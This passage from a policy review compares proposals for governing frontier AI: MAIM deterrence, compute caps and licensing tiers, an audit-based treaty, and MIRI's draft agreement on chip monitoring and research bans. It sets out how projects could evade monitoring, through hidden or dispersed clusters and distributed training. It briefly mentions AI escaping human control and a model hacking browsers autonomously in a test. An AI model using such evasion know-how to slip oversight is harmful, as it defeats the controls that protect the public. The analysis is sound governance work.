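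She illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their controls would become more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing nonproliferation in the real world took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even though bomb-makers couldn't do without enriched uranium.

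Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help power and water companies repair their computer systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), saying that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

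She supports some controls on access. She wants companies to keep their newest models private for a while, which lengthens the buffer. She also thinks export controls make sense for limiting who can build a frontier cluster, and that on-chip features might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. But she objects to plans that expect such measures to keep a fixed capability from terrorists for more than a couple of years. In her experience, many supporters of nonproliferation say when pressed that they want only a year or two of delay, and she thinks they would be more convincing if they said so from the start.

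Sastry and colleagues suggest that defenders may also have more powerful models than attackers. Toner agrees that this will help in some cases, but people still have to install the fixes a model recommends, and operators of old industrial systems are slow to do so. Vaccines still have to be tested and manufactured, however quickly an AI system designs them.

The harder problem for Toner's argument is the length of the buffer. Because of open-weight models, defenders now have only some months, whereas overhauling the security of a country's water supply takes years. Toner admits she doesn't like the world's chances if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together. Her argument shows that compute security can't be permanent, but a short buffer also makes each extra month of delay more valuable. On this basis, Hendrycks and colleagues could keep most of their measures, but they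 would have to give up the idea that compute security works like the control of fissile material, and set a date by which the defences should be ready.

Toner does not address MAIM, and she doubts that adaptation would help much against AI systems that escape human control. For superintelligence, the question is therefore whether the threat of sabotage can last.

### Whether sabotage can reach small or hidden projects

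Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect MAIM to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. Sabotage can disable data centres, but progress in algorithms and hardware doesn't depend on any particular one. With enough improvements, including in methods for training across many sites, a project could pass the old frontier without a big data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still see some value in the delay, which would give researchers time to work on safety.

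Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think a determined state could escape sooner than that by dispersing its hardware or putting it underground. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a government might not notice a rival's AI project, or might see the data centre and misjudge what the model inside can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise holds that rival projects are harder to observe than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

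Even a project that rivals can see may survive an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that developers who discover sabotage can resume from an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI project's chips may be of several types and belong to several companies, and their operators can cut the power when an attack begins. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. A delay of a few months may not deter a government that believes its project could bring it world domination.

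Abecassis also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the red line and the threat applies. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as an ordinary data centre or a target unrelated to AI, but the risk of war would be much higher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a similar danger if cyber defences improve, because missiles would then be the only credible threat left. A government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside.

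Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. States already spy on each other's AI projects, and they don't need a precise red line to deter an attack. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response. They say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to notice and intervene. A state that spends heavily on protecting its project has less to spend on research, and it also reveals its intentions.

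A reader's comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay offers the best answer to the problem of shrinking projects. The commenter accepts that AI may come to need less compute, or less of it in one place, and says that states should then deliberately preserve their vulnerability. They could agree to keep their chips in a few large centres, declare how many they have and leave the buildings unprotected. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground data centre during construction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, makes the compatible point that states can deliberately improve their ability to monitor and sabotage rival projects.

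Gathering nearly all chips into a few open sites could keep MAIM workable for longer by making small hidden clusters difficult to assemble. Suppose a dangerous project now needs 100,000 chips. If the requirement falls 10× a year, the project will need only 100 chips after three years, and at 3× a year it will need about 3,700. But centralizing chips would also require every major power to register its chips and admit inspectors, including to military sites. This would change the kind of plan MAIM is, because the superpowers would have to negotiate most of a treaty, and MAIM's main attraction was that its minimal form didn't need one.

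The threat of sabotage will probably remain useful for several years, because an intelligence recursion requires running thousands of automated researchers at once, which takes far more hardware than a terrorist needs to run a single copy of a model. What the threat achieves depends on how states use that time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push rivals towards verification. Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where inspectors can see a violation before a dangerous model exists.

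### Deterrence proposals in 2026

Work in 2026 has taken up parts of MAIM but has not settled how long it could last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) supports MAIM's premise, warning that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an AI monopoly that threatened its sovereignty. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without racing or restricting the pace of progress. Mueller had co-written one of the earliest critiques of MAIM.

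*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national deterrence strategy that would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions if another state stole its model weights or attacked its AI infrastructure. This would discourage the sabotage that, under MAIM, is meant to restrain both superpowers. If China adopted the same policy, each country would be discouraging the other from such sabotage.

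## Keep the Future Human and the conditional treaty: limits near the 2025 frontier

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival's AI project has become intolerable. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would instead set two legal limits, one on the computation that goes into an AI system and one on how fast the system may run. The first limit was higher than the computation used to train any model by March 2025, so adopting it then would not have outlawed any existing model. In the same month, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty that also starts from a compute threshold, but developers who cross it would face audits rather than a prohibition.

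### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters in AGI to stand for three separate properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without much supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and intelligence is how well it does them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but also narrow, and GPT-4 was general but relied on its user to act. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems strong in all three, because they could replace people outright and nobody would know how to control them.

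Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Such a system would be much more capable than AGI in the usual sense, which is roughly human level, and not far below what most of the other proposals call superintelligence. Aguirre uses "superintelligence" only for anything beyond full AGI.

Aguirre would keep nearly everything else, which he calls "Tool AI". This includes narrow systems with superhuman skill, general systems at about human level, and "oracles" that answer questions but do nothing on their own. Some of the most useful tools need little compute. AlphaFold, for example, used about 1/100,000 as much as GPT-4. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later without AGI, but he thinks people would otherwise lose surprisingly little.

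Systems built as tools may not remain tools. Aguirre admits that pushing one property hard tends to raise the others, and that developers may struggle to build a general, capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser on its own for about $1,000 each. That looks like strong autonomy by Aguirre's definition. It is less clear whether models have expert-level intelligence in all areas. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that six models it tried on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, including the two most capable, all fell short of its standard for employees.

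### Counting every computation behind an answer

The first of Aguirre's four measures is compute accounting. A standards body would define how to count the operations behind a model and measure the speed at which it runs. Developers would report both figures for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they could submit good-faith quarterly estimates, but they would eventually have to attach a cryptographically certified total to each answer their models give.

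Aguirre's count includes any computation that could have changed the answer, from preparing the data to producing the final text. If another AI system generated some of the training data, that system's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's. If a student takes 10^25 FLOP to train on the outputs of a teacher that took 9 × 10^26, the student counts as 9.1 × 10^26. This removes the legal advantage distillation would have if only the final run counted. But a company that distils a foreign rival's model through the rival's paid service may not know the teacher's total, and has little reason to find out.

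Aguirre makes a large exemption for models that developers train and then discard on human judgement. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, including experiments. Aguirre's rules would let a laboratory run as many such experiments as it liked, and researchers use them to find the better algorithms that weaken a cap.

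### Liability and licences

Aguirre doesn't expect a compute cap to stop AGI. Computation is only a rough proxy for capability, and a cap would have to be quite low to exclude every system that could badly disrupt society. He would use caps, his second measure, mainly against superintelligence, and address AGI through liability and tiered regulation, his third and fourth.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove negligence. Aguirre would impose it on systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and would make every company in the supply chain liable for the harm. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a dangerous project to stop. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, provably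 controllable or trained with little compute.

Legislators can clarify liability quickly because they do not have to write detailed technical standards, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre concedes that liability is the wrong tool in the long run for risks to the public. Courts can make a company pay for an accident, but they could not do so after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts themselves. He therefore wants an agency to take over with a licensing system.

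| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with a permanent kill switch |
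| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Tier 3 may also amount to a ban. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure with a good reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof. Such proofs work today for short programs and simple properties, but nobody can yet supply one for the behaviour of a large neural network.

### The two caps

Aguirre proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for everything that goes into a model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system, both counted in 16-bit operations. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion of these per second, so about 101,000 H100s at peak speed would reach the second limit. A cluster of that size would take 116 days to perform 10^27 operations at peak speed, or about 231 days at 50% utilisation. A developer could train on a larger cluster and finish sooner, because the speed limit applies only to running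 a system. The reporting thresholds are both 100 times lower, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s working at peak speed for 116 days.

Aguirre limits computing speed as well as training because a trained model can improve its answers by computing for longer. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text as fast as a person. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 worked through puzzles at great length and would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s to solve them at a person's pace. The cap would therefore allow one system to do that much reasoning at human speed, but not a hundred times faster.

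A speed limit also restricts how many copies of a model can work together. On the same estimates, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to run 10,000 to 100,000 copies of a GPT-4-like model, each at human speed. That rules out the millions of automated researchers Aschenbrenner imagined but still allows a very large automated laboratory. If an "intelligence recursion" needs only thousands of copies, the cap is too loose to prevent one.

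It is also hard to decide what counts as one system. Aguirre measures the rate of computation behind a connected series of outputs, so copies should count together if they exchange results but not if they serve separate customers. Without that distinction, a large company could hardly operate, since OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was already about 17 times the cap. But an inspector would then need some knowledge of the data passing between copies to tell 17 separate services from one system split into 17 parts.

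The amount of work a system can do within the speed cap also grows as hardware improves. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each FLOP/s could do about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. This is possible because running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Better algorithms would increase the work done per FLOP/s further.

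### Frontier models reach the training cap

By late 2026 the frontier had caught up with Aguirre's training limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. The same figures put it at fifty million times GPT-1's 18 quintillion, or about 9 × 10^26. No public estimate from a named source puts a model clearly above the cap, though a company may have passed it without announcing it. Astra may exceed the cap by Aguirre's broader count if earlier models generated part of its training data.

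OpenAI reached this scale later than its earlier pattern suggested. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training in 2025 if it had scaled up as much as previous versions did. OpenAI used much less, so a cap at that level would not have restricted GPT-5, even though the model was clearly better than those Aguirre had in mind when he chose the number.

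Companies could soon routinely exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated capacity per month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 20 runs a month come to 4 × 10^26, and the site would reach the cap in two and a half months. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee to more than double that pace by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. Fairwater could then reach the cap in a week.

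The cap would have been politically easier to adopt in March 2025, when it would have applied only to future models. Adopting it now would force the leading companies to leave expensive new data centres partly idle, or at least to use them for other work.

### From an American pause to an international agency

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe one way to introduce the caps. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips manufactured there. The last category excludes most AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused.

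Within about a year, companies operating in the United States would have to register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would have to build controls into their products, and any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor could be the chip's manufacturer or another authority, and would receive usage data but not the model or its training data. Aguirre thinks existing chips can support a first version through software updates, but a robust one would need new hardware.

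The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would impose the same hardware rules at home and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out. The chips would eventually report to the agency directly, and the limits it agreed with members would become law in each country.

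America could begin a pause alone because it has most of the hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If Lee's forecast for Colossus 2 was about right, the Huawei site would need a year or more to perform 10^27 operations. An American pause would therefore leave some time for negotiation before China could exploit it using one such site, though China could also combine several sites or rent computing power abroad.

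Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and he concedes that requiring remote permission for large clusters looks a lot like nationalising computation. But he considers it much safer than nationalising the most powerful models through a merger of governments and AI companies, which is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted.

### How long the gates have to stay closed

Aguirre gives no date for lifting the caps. He says people might one day choose to build a controllable AGI, or even let machines run the world, but only with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a worldwide discussion. Until then, he wants the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence to stay closed. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own plan.

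Aguirre acknowledges that a compute cap becomes less useful as the computation needed for a given performance falls. One of his footnotes cites a study of image recognition that found this requirement fell 2.5× a year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He did not base his cap of 10^27 FLOP on any estimate of what superintelligence requires. If superintelligence would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the methods of March 2025, the cap would have started with a tenfold margin. At 2.5× a year, that margin would last two and a half years, until about September 2027. At 10× a year, it would have run out in March 2026.

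*Keep the Future Human* proposes letting the international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can prove their systems safe. If the agency cut the training cap to a third of its previous level each year from 2025, the cap would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2030, a fifth of what GPT-4 used. Because the cap covers all the compute behind a model's output, including its training, lowering it would also make existing models above the new limit illegal to run unless the agency exempted them. The first models affected would be old ones that used a lot of compute inefficiently, which are not the dangerous ones. MIRI's draft avoids some of this by starting with a much lower cap, but that would be much more disruptive on the first day.

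As chips get faster, the hardware rules' threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s covers smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre foresees that it might one day cover a single processor. The governor would then have to supervise individual owners, as ControlAI's regulator might after lowering its thresholds.

### Audits instead of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which would stop a project only if auditors judged its risk unacceptable. They give no compute threshold of their own and would leave the choice to AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that several countries have created to test advanced models. The institutes could revise the threshold and add other criteria. The proposals the paper reviews set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China as members.

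For models above the threshold, public auditors would run tests at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. They could also demand a safety case showing that risks stay below a stated level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. Accredited private firms would check the developer's security, its procedures and whether its staff take safety seriously. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike the MAGIC proposal, the treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

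The treaty depends heavily on tests that don't yet work well. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A bad result can also be ambiguous, because a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with AI help could do the laboratory work. Such trials would be slow compared with the pace of model releases.

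Timing is another weakness. Aguirre warns against building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is too dangerous, because its owner will be under pressure to use it and others will try to steal it. Testing during training reduces this problem, but pausing training still leaves a partly trained model that somebody has to guard.

### Falling costs under a cap and under an audit

When better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, both designs need lower thresholds. Setting the threshold too low does less harm under the treaty, because some harmless models would undergo unnecessary audits, whereas Aguirre's agency would forbid useful models. The institutes can therefore lower the threshold early, and they could revise it every couple of months, as some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues recommend. An audit also examines what a model can do, so a surprisingly efficient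 model doesn't pass just because its training stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

Auditors are the limiting resource. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with lower and upper scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. If the institutes also cut the threshold to a third of its level each year, it would fall to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years and cover many more models. Each audit requires specialists with access to a company's most valuable secrets, so a simple numerical cap would be much easier to administer.

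Aguirre's plan is more adaptable than compute caps alone would be, because its tiers depend on a system's properties and have no minimum compute. A small model with high autonomy, generality and intelligence would need approval, whereas the conditional treaty would not cover it if its compute fell below the threshold. Aguirre's liability rules partly undo this advantage by giving a safe harbour to models well below the caps, which could mean anything up to 10^26 FLOP. To claim it, a developer need only supply credible estimates of the model's compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in March 2026 could match one that would have needed 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. The plan would stay effective for longer if it dropped this exemption or tied it to capability tests.

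Neither design does much about a group that trains a dangerous model on a few dozen older processors of its own, since it could avoid both the treaty's customer checks at cloud companies and Aguirre's controls on chips. For the large companies that regulators can see, the treaty's audits should work better than a fixed cap as costs fall, if the tests are good enough and a government will act on the results. The second condition may be harder to meet, because Scholefield and colleagues leave final enforcement to each state. If Chinese auditors judged an American model too dangerous and American auditors disagreed, the US government would decide whether to pause.

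## MIRI's draft agreement: a low cap, monitored chips and restricted research (2025)

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would take the decision to stop a dangerous project away from the developer's own government, where the conditional treaty leaves it. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any sizeable training run in a member country, and runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, would be illegal. It is also the only one of the five proposals that would ban research into better training methods, and this ban is its main answer to falling compute requirements.

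The agreement grew out of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website carries an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's technical governance team published its revision in November 2025. The team acknowledges that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

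Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a slightly higher bar than "nearly all" of them. Their legal definition instead covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

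### Two governments with a veto each

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent to its decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, which either government could veto. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would get a vote only if the council admitted them as members.

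The book's version looked more like a United Nations agency, with its own inspectors and a 15-seat council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council would have made most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues leave much of the checking to the American and Chinese governments, which already have satellites and spies. The technical body would pass everything it learns to both governments. Scher and colleagues believe neither government would accept assurances about its rival without its own evidence.

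A council of two is easier to set up, but it is harder for it to enforce the agreement against its own members. A country that suspects a secret site can request a "challenge inspection", and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. Because approval requires consensus, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The same problem arises when the council has to decide whether either country has broken the agreement. In the book's version, eight of the 15 members could have approved an inspection.

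The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a country no right to refuse one. However, Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used the procedure. If a country blocked an inspection, the other government could still treat the refusal as evidence and respond with sanctions or worse.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest including it through an arrangement like the one it has with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

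### The limits on training

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Medium training runs | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Large training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a medium run would submit its code, its data and a compute estimate. On-site inspectors from both governments would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The book's version was more lenient, since a run would have counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Both versions allow exemptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above 10^24 FLOP.

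The cap is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. A training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. The agreement would halt frontier AI development, but people could keep using existing models, including those in ChatGPT.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the thresholds are so low. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them before training. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because they assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI would therefore cap training compute well below the current frontier.

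MIRI calls the thresholds a gamble. The gamble is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little even if somebody illegally discovers new methods afterwards.

A fixed cap permits more capable models the longer governments negotiate. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, then after two years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that previously needed 9 × 10^24. At the 20× a year that Scher later forecast, it would match one that previously needed 4 × 10^26, not far below Grok 4's training compute. At that rate, a cap set well below the 2025 frontier would permit models close to it. The two governments could set a lower cap when they signed, but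 that would subject more ordinary computing to the rules.

### Why sixteen chips

The limit on unregistered hardware is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if their machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one task. The speed threshold is meant to cover clusters split between buildings, and it is higher than the speed of home internet connections.

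The training limits follow from this number. With 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation, 16 of the chips manage

**16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second**

At this rate, 10^22 operations take about 7.3 days and 10^24 take about two years. The agreement counts eight-bit operations in full, so a developer can't halve the official total by using less precise numbers.

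A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to reach the monitoring threshold by accident, and someone who wanted to exceed the cap using unregistered chips would have to run them for two years. MIRI thinks such a long run might be noticed, but concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. The book had mentioned eight as a clearly safe number.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is easier to break. At the same rate, 16 chips would reach it in 73 days, so a small group could illegally modify a downloaded model. For now, limited memory makes this harder with the largest open models, which 16 H100s can barely hold even without the extra memory training requires, but smaller models fit easily.

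### Registering the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into declared facilities. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Owners could keep their property. Large data centres would stay in place under monitoring, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely.

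An appendix to the agreement gives a slower timetable, which allows up to two years for the smallest clusters.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time the cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the training times. If the owner of a hidden cluster started an illegal run on the day the agreement took effect, inspectors who kept to the schedule would arrive at about the time the run reached the cap. The schedule works only while dangerous training takes at least 10^24 FLOP. If the dangerous amount fell to a tenth of that, a 100-chip cluster could reach it in 12 days, but inspectors would have until day 100 to find the cluster.

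Members would also monitor chip factories, from those making memory and processors to those assembling servers, and halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. The revised text lets the council limit the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. In declared data centres, the technical body would use inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. If it couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

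Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips and no machines for making them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring. Members could buy chips freely, but they would need the council's consent to buy chip-making machines, because a factory would keep making chips for years after its owner left the agreement.

### When a member may use force

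The agreement turns the threat behind MAIM into a written rule. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build a superintelligence could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. It would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

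Stating the rule in advance should make deterrence more credible. An illegal cluster or training run is also a clearer trigger than MAIM's, which is a rival's project that looks alarming. The safeguards against abuse are weaker, because the acting country judges the evidence itself and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the United States bombed a data centre on the basis of a false report, the council could condemn the strike only with American consent. A promise not to retaliate would also be unreliable if the target were in China or the United States.

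### The ban on research

If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls to a third each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large as the year before to get the same protection. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single H100 within three years. According to MIRI's summary of the agreement, an H100 is only 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore prevent the decline by restricting the research that causes it.

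A steady decline in the compute needed for training would at least give inspectors some warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about another sudden improvement like the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. They also argue that much better methods probably exist, since people learn from far less data than AI models do. Approaches other than neural networks might need so little hardware that chip controls would miss them.

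The agreement restricts research in four areas:

- methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- training spread across many sites, or designed to avoid the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

Distributed training is on the list because it could let developers get around the chip limits even without better algorithms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers reports that developers could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using hardware too small to trigger monitoring. More efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find.

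The technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which members would have to prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. The best chance of a ruling came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case.

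The ban is narrower than in the book's version, which covered any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into other kinds of AI. The revision explicitly protects specialised work such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The narrower scope makes the ban easier to accept but harder to apply, because a researcher may not know whether an improvement is significant until after testing it. Small improvements also compound, so five independent savings of 1.5× would together save 7.6×, slightly more than the transformer did.

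A whitelist of permitted techniques, also new in the revision, avoids part of this problem. It would apply only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, which could use no other methods. Inspectors would then look for unfamiliar code instead of judging how much an innovation helped. An unlisted method would also be evidence that somebody had done illegal research.

### Changing the limits in time

Some progress would continue despite the ban, so the technical body would test newly trained models to check whether the thresholds were still low enough. These tests would miss some of the danger, because testing models built only with listed techniques gives little evidence of what a secret method could do.

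If the body found a problem, its director could immediately lower the training limits, shrink the permitted cluster or widen the research ban. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members would also hold a full review every three years. These reviews alone would be much too slow, because if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold between reviews.

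The emergency power is the best provision in any of the five proposals for dealing with falling costs, but it is subject to the same two vetoes. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but it makes tightening them just as hard. A government whose companies had invested heavily in clusters just below the limit would have a reason to refuse a lower one. The draft would be stronger if emergency reductions stayed in force until both governments agreed to reverse them.

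### Leaving the agreement

The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave if "extraordinary events" (a phrase common in arms-control treaties) threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its registered clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective actions if it tried to build a superintelligence.

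These terms might work for a small country, but nobody could force the United States or China to dismantle its data centres. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions. A superpower would also gain a lot by leaving without notice. A site with 100,000 H100s, running at the speed assumed above, could exceed the cap in under three hours and match Grok 4's training compute in about 58 days.

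Breakout time is this short because the agreement lets existing chips keep working. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories. They left the chips in use because they expect inspectors to notice a violation and other countries to act quickly, and because people benefit from current AI. Gathering the chips in declared facilities makes them easier to disable or bomb.

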